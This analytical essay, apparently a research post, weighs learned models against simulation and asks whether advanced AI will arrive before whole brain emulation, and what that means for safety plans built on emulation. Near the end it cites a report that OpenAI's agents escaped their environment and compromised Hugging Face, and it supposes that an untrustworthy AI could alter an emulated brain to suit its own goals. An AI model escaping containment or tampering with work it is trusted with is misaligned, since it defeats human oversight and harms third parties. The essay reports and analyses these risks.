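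Reliance on human knowledge does not by itself explain which methods lost, though Sutton's defenders could argue that simulation belongs on the losing side because a force field is human knowledge. The equations of fluid flow are also human knowledge, and solvers built on them still outperform learned models on simple flows. The winning systems contain human knowledge as well. Hassabis calls AlphaFold 2 a hybrid system, and Michael Nielsen, in an essay on Sutton's argument, points out that Deep Blue judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge of chess.

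Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. Work in chemistry mostly contradicts him. Sargsyan and Hsu report that networks that carry rotational symmetry through their internal calculations do far better than networks of the same size that enforce it only on the output. Creed and colleagues describe a "Bittersweet Lesson", the view that symmetry, locality and conservation laws are facts about the world and worth building in. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, quoted by Nielsen, thinks Sutton's lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. That seems right, though it doesn't justify building in every physical formula. Wagen doubted that adding explicit electrical forces to learned potentials would help in the long run, and adding a formula for them made almost no difference in Eastman and colleagues' tests on small molecules.

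To explain why simulation lost, Sutton's argument needs an account of which errors computing can reduce. A simulation's error is roughly

error = a + b(C),

where a comes from the equations and b(C) shrinks as the amount of computing C grows. Suppose a is 1, b starts at 2, and b halves with every tenfold increase in computing. A hundredfold increase then cuts the total from 3 to 1.5, but no computer can bring it below 1. Training can reduce a itself, if the data contain the correction. A learned model has a floor too, but errors and gaps in its data set that floor.

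The argument also depends on reusing the trained model, which produces the saving in the break-even calculation. Sargsyan and Hsu describe this as storing knowledge in the network's parameters instead of starting again with each new molecule. Shipway and colleagues judge that training a learned weather model takes substantially less computing than continuing to run a physics-based one.

Sargsyan and Hsu support their point by comparing the 10³³ to 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules with the one to ten million parameters of a good learned potential. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Newton's law of gravitation covers every possible orbit with a single constant. A network's advantage is that it stores a shortcut to the answer, while someone using a law has to compute the answer each time.

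### The case for simulation

A law with one constant needs very little data. In a footnote to *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Knight Lee turns this into an argument for simulation. A simulation may consist of millions of identical parts that share the same parameters. If a million parts have ten parameters each, a model that fits every part separately has ten million numbers to learn, and one that treats the parts as identical has ten. The simulation then needs far less data, as long as the real system is also made of identical parts arranged in the same way. Lee disclaims any expertise, but the argument has a sound statistical basis. For a simple regression with k fitted parameters and n data points, the expected squared error, leaving out noise in the outcome itself, is about

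b² + σ²k/n,

where b is the error that remains because the model has the wrong form, and σ is the noise in the data. Take σ = 1, a simulation with 10 parameters and b² = 0.1, and a flexible model with 500 parameters and no error of form. With 1,000 data points, the simulation's error is 0.11 and the flexible model's is 0.5. With 100,000 points, the simulation is stuck at about 0.1 while the flexible model reaches 0.005. They are equal at 4,900 points. Large neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, but it shows why a big archive and flawed equations together favour learning, and why scarce data and good equations favour simulation.

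Several examples support this argument. Chatain and colleagues' solver, with only a few coefficients to fit, beat neural networks even on unfamiliar cases. Simulations using a single force field folded 12 different proteins. Lappalainen and colleagues' fly model needed only 734 learned parameters because neurons of the same type shared them.

Physical rules can also help a learned model in new conditions. Sargsyan and Hsu give the example of DM21, a learned functional trained to obey exact rules about fractional charge and spin. Its designers supplied the rules only for single atoms, but DM21 also behaved correctly on a chain of 24 hydrogen atoms, where conventional functionals produced a false magnetic pattern.

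The worm *C. elegans* is a problem for the argument, because nobody has emulated even its small nervous system. It has many kinds of neurons, so sharing parameters among them saves much less than sharing them among water molecules. Lee proposes starting at the level of chemistry, where the parts are identical. Chemistry simulations would be used to build models of proteins, then cell components, whole cells and eventually a developing brain, with a fast learned model at each level. Each level would be checked against experiments, but errors could still pass from one level to the next, as Jumper said of protein simulation, which has only three layers of approximation.

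Learned models can also share parameters. Behler and Parrinello's learned potentials use the same parameters for every atom of a given element. According to *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), building in physics reduces the data a model needs but may build in the wrong physics, while a model with few assumptions needs more data and may learn accidental correlations. Lee's argument is therefore a good reason to put correct structure into a model, but not to avoid learning the rest.

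### What this predicts for the brain

Learning did best where researchers had data about what they wanted to predict, a trusted way to score predictions, and an existing calculation that was computationally demanding or badly fitted. Brain models have many badly fitted parts, but researchers lack the data and a trusted way to score the models' predictions.

The MICrONS dataset, which pairs wiring with activity in about 0.2% of one mouse's brain, is the nearest thing to a Protein Data Bank for brains. A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research wants to add the chemical signature of each connection to the wiring, along with images of the whole animal's activity as it behaves. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides emulation into scanning a brain and working out how its parts function, and treats these as largely independent problems. They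 are less independent for training a model, because the training examples have to show which structures go with which behaviour.

Brain research isn't organised to produce such an archive. Schons describes emulation work as siloed across academic laboratories, and until Zanichelli and colleagues published their report, many of the field's estimates were in private spreadsheets. Simulations can't supply the training data instead, as they did in chemistry, because nobody has a brain simulation accurate enough to learn from. The field also has no agreed test of whether an emulation is faithful, and ZAPBench can't serve as one. Nor can an emulation skip the intermediate steps and predict only the outcome, since its purpose is to reproduce the brain's internal dynamics.

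Copying a particular person is harder still. Laboratories that study ribonuclease all study essentially the same molecule, so their results can be combined. But data from other people increase n in the formula above only for features that people share. For one person's memories, n includes only data from that person's brain or records. This is a problem for both emulations and learned copies.

A typical brain is a more promising target than a particular individual's, because researchers can combine data from many animals, as they did for the mouse twin. Ila Fiete of the McGovern Institute sees promise in early studies that combine a wiring map with training to infer what individual neurons do. On this evidence, a good hybrid model of a typical fly or fish should arrive well before a faithful copy of any one person, whatever the method.

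## Which path to advanced AI arrives first

For decades, some forecasters expected the first machine with human-level ability to be a copied human brain. Learned models are now much closer to that ability than any brain emulation, though the scientific cases provide less of the evidence for this than they might seem to.

### Forecasts of emulation

The economist Robin Hanson made the case for emulation in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He argued that designing an intelligent system from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. Computers would keep getting faster, so they could match the brain's power well before programmers knew what to run on them. For emulation, neuroscientists would only have to learn how the brain's small parts, such as synapses and cells, respond to one another. With a good enough model of each part and a scan of one brain, a computer could run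 the whole brain. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she knows the language it is written in.

Hanson's argument depends on its first step, which he headed "If A.I. Is Hard". A year earlier, in *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec had ranked the routes differently. He called directly imitating nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining a working brain is so tedious, and expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems.

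When Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008, Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he thought emulation was "the most likely route to artificial intelligence". His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by emulations, or "ems", and gives a reason to think AI is hard. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their specialties had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years, and they typically answered 5 to 10%. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, whereas he expected ems within about a century. *The coming AI phase change* (2016) contrasts his estimate of a couple of centuries with expert polls, whose median guess was the 2040s. Hanson's calculation assumes that each specialty advances separately and at a constant rate. Neither assumption held for language models, because one training method improved translation, programming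 and mathematics together.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom thought AI might plausibly be the first route to superintelligence, but that nobody could tell how many obstacles remained. He gave brain emulation some chance of being quicker and a strong case for succeeding eventually, since it needed steady improvements in technology more than new theory. Even if emulation advanced quickly, he expected AI to arrive first, because researchers could use partial knowledge of the brain to build "neuromorphic" AI before they could copy a whole brain. He considered genetic enhancement, brain–computer interfaces and better-organised groups of people less promising routes to full superintelligence.

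In the same year, Anders Sandberg turned the roadmap's reasoning into a probability model. In outline, the program draws a random date for each thing an emulation needs and takes the last of them,

T = max(T_computing, T_scanning, T_neuroscience),

then repeats this many times. Assuming that emulation succeeds at all, the model gave a 25% chance of it by about 2047, 50% by 2059 and 75% by 2074. Taking the last date makes a large difference. If three independent requirements each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three are ready is only 12.5%.

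### The brain as a measure of computing

Other forecasters used the brain to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need, without proposing to copy it. In a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith multiplied the number of synapses by how often signals reach them and by the operations each signal might require:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals a second × 1 to 100 operations = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

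He compared this with other methods, such as scaling up from the computing power needed to do the retina's work. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. A single H100 chip can do about that many at low precision.

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of the computing power needed for a level 5 emulation was ten million times higher than Carlsmith's, because it covered the electrical currents inside every neuron. Carlsmith estimated what a program would need to perform as well as a brain by any method.

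Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's figure in 2020 to estimate the computing needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her estimates, the lifetime anchor, treats childhood and early adulthood as the brain's training run. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

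One of Cotra's estimates of the computing needed to train advanced AI counts all the computing done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She put most weight on mid-range estimates, which assume a neural network that runs about as many operations a second as a brain and needs as much training as trends in earlier networks suggest. She projected falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets, and reached a median arrival date of around 2050.

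Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, but the estimate was very uncertain, with 17 orders of magnitude between her lowest and highest anchors. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the lifetime anchor. GPT-4 was not transformative AI, though Cotra had given that anchor little weight.

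### Forecasts from AI's own performance

Forecasters can now measure AI's progress directly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

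Cotra now works at METR and forecasts from these horizons. In January 2026, her median guess for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that by March this already felt much too low, because the best estimate for a new model was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure was close to her original guess, though METR had changed the tasks.

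*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives forecasts from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. All the forecasters predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with this AI would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human ones. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

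Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. A result this unexpected is reason both to revise the forecast and to doubt the measurement. Outsiders can't check the measurement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

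The group's forecast dates also change a lot. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

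### How much the doubts about AI forecasts matter

Statistical problems with the time horizon look manageable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human task times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes, so some past growth in the horizon was easier to achieve than it looked. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time.

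A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are unlike ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, forecasts extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times the figure from Google's. OpenAI's figure was also growing much more slowly than the trend predicted. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

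A rough calculation shows how much this affects which path arrives first. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 74 times METR's 27-hour horizon, so reaching a horizon of one working year would take 6.2 more doublings. Naam's factor of 41 would add another 5.4 doublings. The table also includes a doubling time of 12 months.

| Horizon in November 2026 | One working year, doubling every 3.6 months | One working year, doubling every 12 months |
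|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | Autumn 2028 | Early 2033 |
| 41 times shorter, or about 40 minutes | Spring 2030 | Mid-2038 |

Even the slowest case comes about a decade before the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, and about two decades before Sandberg's median. The roadmap's estimate of "before mid-century" is also later than the slowest case.

A model could complete year-long tasks with checkable answers and still not be AGI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If learned AI stopped short of AGI, the most likely reason would be that it lacked this kind of judgement, which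 the time horizon doesn't measure. Brain emulation would then have decades to catch up, as Hanson imagined in 1994.

### Hanson after *The Age of Em*

Hanson has become more confident in his scenario. In the book, he gave it at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future, and in a later post on Overcoming Bias he raised this to 80%. He was still presenting the scenario in the Foresight Institute talk *The Age of EM* (2026).

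Hanson expects software to take over many jobs before ems do, and ems to win some of them back once they cost less than human workers, so the 80% is not a forecast that ems will arrive before capable AI. He argues that software beats people today partly because its hardware keeps improving while brains don't, an advantage ems would share because they would run on the same hardware. He also thinks that the brain's software is unusually well integrated, whereas programmers build from separate modules that are quick to write but soon go out of date. If so, matching brains at what they do best would take unrealistically large investments for a long time. He calls it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to invent AGI through a few key insights.

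Events have supported part of this. AI has improved over several years at several companies, and no single team has taken a decisive lead. But a large language model is a single trained network that does many kinds of mental work, not a collection of separately written modules, and companies have been willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in such networks.

In *Lena, or the road not taken*, Mikhail Belkin reaches the opposite conclusion from Hanson about demand for emulated brains, or ems. He argues that evolution had no reason to make brains good at modern jobs, so having a simulated brain write computer code makes no more sense than having a human do long division. Hanson's ems would need to do some jobs better or more cheaply than the AI of their time, which will probably be much better than today's.

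### What the scientific cases add

Protein structure prediction is the closest parallel to AGI. AlphaFold only had to predict a protein's final structure, so it could succeed even if it got the folding route wrong. AGI is similarly defined by what a system can do, so a learned model could qualify without working as a brain does.

Human writing then served as the training data. It was far larger than the Protein Data Bank, and nobody had to label the examples, because training can compare each word the network predicts with the word that came next in the text. Belkin likewise points out that capturing what people do never required simulating a person.

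Current AI, like learned models in science, tends to be weaker where results are hard to score. Companies can train models further by trial and error where a program can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics. This is much harder for choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes years to confirm. Similarly, learned models of cells have struggled partly because researchers can't agree on how to score them.

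The analogy with scientific prediction is weak, though, as a forecast of which path to advanced AI arrives first. AlphaFold and GraphCast are famous because they succeeded, so reasoning from them alone means selecting the evidence by its outcome. Of the eight scientific questions compared earlier, learned models lead on accuracy in two, protein structure and weather, and save computing in five.

The failures count against the analogy to different degrees. In simple fluid flow, networks lost to efficient solvers built on reliable equations. Brain emulation has nothing like those solvers, so this failure gives little reason to expect emulation to win. The cell models' failure is more troubling because a large archive did not help them beat simple addition, and a large archive of text could also have failed to produce general intelligence. In 2015, a forecaster could reasonably have argued that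 text records people's conclusions but omits most of the thinking behind them, much as RNA counts omit most of a cell's state. Only training large models on text could settle the question.

Those models have also made the analogy nearly redundant. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who learns some evidence E should update as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(E if AI comes first) / P(E if emulation comes first).

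Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds that AI will arrive before brain emulation, and thinks learned models were twice as likely to overtake simulation in science if AI comes first. Her odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. If AI's own progress is 50 times as likely in that case, that evidence alone raises her estimate from 50% to 98%, and adding the scientific record raises it only to 99%. Even this overstates the gain, because the two pieces of evidence overlap. AlphaFold 2 and language models both rely on attention, so their successes are partly evidence for the same method.

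Learned models' success in scientific prediction helps explain why learned AI advanced so quickly, but it offered little independent evidence in advance that this would happen. AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 in November 2020, six months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and the learned weather models came later.

### How the order could still change

A long halt to AI development would give brain emulation more time. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a news report that Anthropic has delayed training its next model and introduced a two-week wait for AI self-improvement, and another that OpenAI has called for a slower pace without committing to concrete measures. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) describes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on what legislation to pace AI should contain. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

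On Schons's optimistic dates, emulation would come first only if a halt lasted until at least the late 2040s. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 32% chance of lasting 22 years (0.95²²). With a 10% annual chance of collapse, it would have about a 10% chance of lasting that long. The halt would also have to exempt emulation research, which uses learned models to trace neurons and would need very large computing clusters to run a human brain.

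Much more funding could make emulation arrive sooner. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people worldwide who work specifically on it. A 2026 LessWrong memo, based on rough calculations made with help from the AI model Claude, estimates that imaging one human brain with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost roughly $100 billion. AI companies spend more than that in a year. Researchers can run microscopes in parallel, but they would still have to work out how synapses learn, and test their methods on a fly and a mouse before a human. If more funding halved the time in Schons's optimistic schedule, a human emulation would arrive around 2037, at about the same time as advanced AI in the slowest case in the table. Emulation would therefore need both a huge increase in spending and very slow progress in AI to have a real chance of coming first.

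Brain research could also speed up AI before anyone completes an emulation, as Bostrom expected. This would change how AGI arrived, but emulation would still come second. The effect has been small recently. According to a list in the memo, mostly Claude's work, neuroscience contributed directly to two of 20 major advances in deep learning, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks of 1989. In the same list, five more advances have a weak connection to neuroscience, and the other 13, including the transformer, have no meaningful contribution from it.

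Someone else might classify a few of these differently, and past averages are a poor guide to rare discoveries. The memo therefore also includes a scenario with a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea that saves AI researchers five years. The expected saving is 0.2 × 5 years, or one year per decade. That is far more than the past five years suggest, but if current methods lead to AGI within a few years, such an idea could save little time.

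### Emulation built by AI

If AGI comes first, AI systems could take over much of the research on emulation, and Sandberg's and Schons's dates might be far too late. The memo estimates that a human emulation would still take at least about a year. A superintelligent AI could trace neurons, correct errors and design experiments very quickly, so most of the remaining delay would come from physical work.

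Learning how neurons change with experience is probably the least predictable part of brain emulation. One approach is to grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, then preserve and stain them to see what changed. The neurons need one to three months to mature, and measuring a neuron destroys it, so each neuron shows the result at only one moment. A million measurements might cost about $100 million, and 100 million might cost $5 to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many an emulation needs. An AI could instead simulate synapses molecule by molecule, but with current algorithms each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a physical one.

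The AI would then have to test the whole process on at least one mouse. Slicing destroys the brain, so if a human scan left out an important protein, nobody could measure it afterward. The memo allows two months for each round of building and testing, which is optimistic.

Scanning a human brain would require swelling, staining and imaging about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each. One published method images 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, or about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, so a single microscope would need nearly 900,000 years. A faster type of microscope captures 56 times as much data per second, so about 16,000 of them would be needed to finish in a year, or about 64,000 to finish in three months. These last two estimates assume the detail of the first method at the speed of the second, a combination no existing machine offers.

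More microscopes can't shorten the chemistry, which takes at least several weeks. According to the memo, even a superintelligence probably couldn't avoid slicing altogether. Tracing synapses requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres, but functional MRI of a living brain resolves about 100 micrometres, more than 6,000 times too coarse in each direction.

The memo's fastest estimate for all the stages together is about six months and $10 billion, if nearly everything works the first time. Its realistic estimate is more than a year. Checking the result could add to this. The author estimates that an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed, so testing whether it stays mentally stable for a simulated year would take at least 2.4 months. An AI only as capable as human experts would need longer at every stage.

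If AGI arrived in 2030 and this work took three years, the first human emulation would run in 2033, about 15 years before Schons's optimistic date. The quickest route to an emulation may therefore be to build AGI first, if someone is still willing to pay for one.

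## Whether safety plans can still rely on brain emulation

If AGI will probably arrive before brain emulation, some of AI safety researchers' earlier hopes for emulation no longer make sense. They have proposed at least five uses for it. Emulations could be the first advanced AI, with other kinds following later or never. A company or government could copy a few trusted people and have the copies do safety research during a critical period. Researchers could improve one emulation step by step until it became a superintelligence with human values. They could also study an emulation as a working example of those values. Finally, they could use partial findings about the brain to make ordinary AI safer, without building an emulation at all.

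### The case for starting from a human brain

Emulation appeals to safety planners mainly because nobody would have to write down human values or train a machine to have them. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report on a two-day meeting, describes emulations as software that would be aligned with humans because it came from human brains. Emulations would also have a familiar psychology, and Salamon argues in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, that people could prepare safety measures further in advance for minds like their own. Supporters can add that outsiders could see emulation coming, since its developers would first have to succeed with flies and mice and would need to build large scanning facilities.

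Bostrom weighed these advantages in *Superintelligence* and found problems with each. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary, people understand how ordinary minds perform but not how a modified emulation would behave, whereas engineers can design an AI to be understood. An emulation might need to be more faithful to inherit someone's values than to do useful work, and human values are often not very nice. Emulations might also change the world more gradually than AI would, which would leave more time to respond but make several rival powers more likely to emerge.

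Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They were less sure, but thought it might also help to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because more people would then be ready to run as emulations at the start. Much also depended on computer security, because emulations are more likely to destabilise world politics if attackers can easily steal computing time.

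Neither of their main conditions looks more likely to hold today. Processors are much faster than in 2014 and will be faster still by the time anyone can emulate a human. Security is also in doubt. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

### Emulations as the first advanced AI

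Even if emulations came first, somebody would probably build other kinds of AI later. Salamon points out that if human researchers can design AGI, simulated ones can do it faster. The world would then go through two dangerous transitions, with a total risk of

1 − (1 − e)(1 − r),

where e is the chance of catastrophe from emulations and r is the chance of catastrophe from the AI that follows. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk and that emulations carry 5%. Emulation first is then safer only if it reduces the later risk from AI to below about 16%. It might do so, because emulations could think nearly as fast as the new AI and would have more time to prepare for it. Bostrom thought emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but he was unsure about the total.

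He thought emulation was more worth promoting if people seemed unlikely to learn to control AI, and if emulation and AI were likely to arrive at about the same time. When the arrival dates are close, extra funding can change which comes first. The dates are now probably a decade or more apart.

In 2023, Foresight Institute listed three conditions for the plan: AGI must not be extremely near, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation greatly, and that effort must not create other serious risks. The most optimistic speaker, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human within five years and thought a full scan could cost less than $100 million. Most of those five years have passed, and nobody has yet mapped even a whole mouse brain.

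The best reply to the objection about timing is that governments could delay AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, and suggests making people more intelligent before anyone tries again. Emulation could come first if the halt lasted long enough, but relying on it for safety is no longer realistic without such a halt.

### Copies of trusted people

A smaller plan is to copy a few safety researchers and let them work faster than their rivals. Salamon gives the example of a country four years ahead in an arms race, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If its emulations ran 1,000 times faster than people, those four years would give them 4,000 years of working time.

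The 2026 LessWrong memo on emulation gives a limit of about five times human speed, at which the four-year lead would provide only 20 years of subjective time. The limit exists because the program has to update the neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before they start the next. At five times human speed, each step can take 20 microseconds, and the neuron calculations take about 11 of those. At ten times human speed, each step can take only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neuron calculations alone.

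The memo also estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips like Nvidia's H100. Memory determines this number more than calculation does. A neuron fires only about once a second, so the program can ignore a synapse until a signal reaches it, but it still has to store the state of every synapse. That would take roughly 1 to 3.5 petabytes, depending on how many weak synapses it can leave out, and each chip holds 80 gigabytes. With 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an emulation costs

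20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour.

A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. At five times human speed, the emulation would do an hour of human work for $8,000, still 40 times as much. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

These costs rule out emulations as ordinary workers, but not necessarily as a small group of trusted advisers. Running ten of them day and night for a year would cost about $3.5 billion, which a large AI company could afford if it had no other source of trustworthy work. Better chips would reduce the price, and training a smaller network to imitate the emulation might too, since Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match a brain's abilities is several hundred times lower than the memo's. But a network that imitated someone well for a few seconds might not change its beliefs over several months as that person would.

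A slightly wrong learning rule could be a bigger problem than cost. Some rules involve long delays. In one part of the brain, a new taste starts molecular changes that fade after three to eight hours, which seems to explain how nausea long after a meal can put someone off the food. A model that covered only the last few seconds would miss this. According to the memo, antidepressants alter emotional processing, lack of sleep impairs memory, and a single small genetic difference measurably affects how people think. An emulation with similar errors might talk sensibly but have different emotions and judgement from the volunteer. Wiring errors matter too, and Linssen and Koene (2025) warn in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that missed synapses could erase or distort memories.

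Linssen and Koene propose testing the emulation on a wide range of skills and comparing its behaviour with the volunteer's. Because scanning destroys the brain, the volunteer would have to take the tests beforehand. Researchers could also restart the emulation from a saved copy every day so that errors had less time to build up, but the emulation would then have to rely on notes to continue its research.

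A perfect copy might not stay trustworthy either, because it would have unusual power in circumstances that no human has experienced. Salamon responds that researchers could run the same person through many tests, restarting each time, and give the copies narrow, closely supervised roles. However, copies of one person share the same weaknesses. Suppose each of 100 candidates has a 5% chance of abusing power in some situation. The chance that most of them do so is almost zero if they are different people who choose independently, but it could be close to 5% if they are all copies of one person. A company would therefore do better to copy several people, even though this would require several scans.

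Tests and restarts would also raise a moral problem, because the emulation might be a conscious person. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real ones. By the same reasoning, restarting a human emulation every day would erase a person's memories each time, and a faulty emulation might suffer. Volunteers could consent before the scan, and researchers could ask the emulation whether it still agreed. People also know far more about what a human mind needs than about what, if anything, an AI needs. These are reasons to treat emulations carefully, but they don't justify every experiment the safety plan might require.

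The plan is also weaker if AGI arrives first and builds most of the emulation, because people couldn't check 170 trillion synapses by hand, and an untrustworthy AI could alter the copy to suit its own goals. Salamon mentions using a partly controlled AI to build emulations, which might work if independent systems checked each stage. The company would still need considerable trust in its AI before it could trust the people that AI had copied. The plan could help a company that had AI good enough for neuroscience but didn't trust it with larger decisions, and that had a year or more to wait.

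### Improving an emulation into a superintelligence

The step-by-step plan would start with a faithful emulation. Researchers might add neurons or change how synapses learn, keep the changes that helped, and repeat. If the emulation kept its values throughout, it would become a superintelligence that cared about people.

Emulation was attractive because human psychology is familiar, but that familiarity would become less relevant with each change to the emulated brain. Salamon compares the brain to badly organised computer code and warns that edited brains could "become inhuman fast". If small chemical changes can alter a personality, making someone far more intelligent could alter it much more. According to the memo, these effects would probably be harder to interpret than changes to an AI whose designers control its structure.

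Supporters of emulation can reply that researchers could make each change in a copy, test it against the original and go back if something looked wrong, which nobody can do with a living brain. But the tests would have to be extremely reliable. If each change had a 2% chance of causing a harmful shift in values that the tests missed, the chance of making 50 changes without such a shift would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The tests would probably also get less reliable as the emulation became better at understanding them.

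Competitors would have little reason to wait while this went on, because they could improve ordinary AI more easily. This plan therefore needs a longer halt than the plan for trusted copies, which would produce some useful work soon after the first successful scan. People who want a halt followed by human enhancement could pursue biological methods instead. Those methods would be slower and probably produce smaller gains, but they don't require killing anyone to scan a brain.

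### An emulation as a reference for human values

An AI developer unsure what people would want in an unfamiliar situation could ask an emulation. Consulting one would take far less computing than running a large workforce of them. Researchers could also ask the same emulation a question many times, changing one fact at a time, without it remembering earlier answers, an experiment they can't run as exactly on living people.

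Living people are much easier to consult, though, and there are billions of them. They disagree about values, so one emulation couldn't represent everyone, and each additional one would require destroying another brain. Language models have already learned a great deal about human moral views from text. An emulation would be most useful for finding out what someone would conclude after years of reflection, which neither a survey nor a language model can measure directly. But errors in the emulation's learning rules would do the most damage in that use, and researchers would have the least evidence to check the results against.

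This plan can tolerate emulation arriving late better than the others can, if important decisions about the future can wait. But an emulation would come too late to help train the first AGI, so developers will have to rely on interviews, experiments and text.

### Safety research from partial knowledge of the brain

The plan that relies on partial brain research doesn't need a finished emulation. Patrick Mineault and colleagues' 2024 roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, considers possible uses of neuroscience, including training AI on recordings of brain activity, copying how the senses cope with unfamiliar inputs, and using neuroscientists' methods to study what happens inside artificial networks. The digital twin of mouse visual cortex, published the following year, is the kind of model that could support this work. It predicted responses to new kinds of images, but this doesn't show that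 an AI trained on its activity would be safer.

A group at the Foresight workshop proposed quick experiments with brain–computer interfaces. The group thought the first round could take less than six months and that each experiment would cost less than $1 million. Some experiments would use the interface to improve people's abilities, and another would discourage an AI from forming internal states unlike those of a human brain. But an AI could represent images or words much as a brain does and still have different goals, so researchers would also have to measure its behaviour.

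Some people who would welcome a faithful emulation still oppose research towards one. Like Bostrom, they expect AI developers to use partial results long before anyone can copy a whole person. A project that got between 5% and 95% of the way could do harm without producing a trustworthy human mind. Discovering the brain's learning rules would be especially risky, because an emulation could not think for more than a few minutes without them, and AI developers could use them too. Such a large project would also be hard to keep secret for many years. Salamon also acknowledges that better brain imaging, neuroscience and hardware would speed up brain-like AI.

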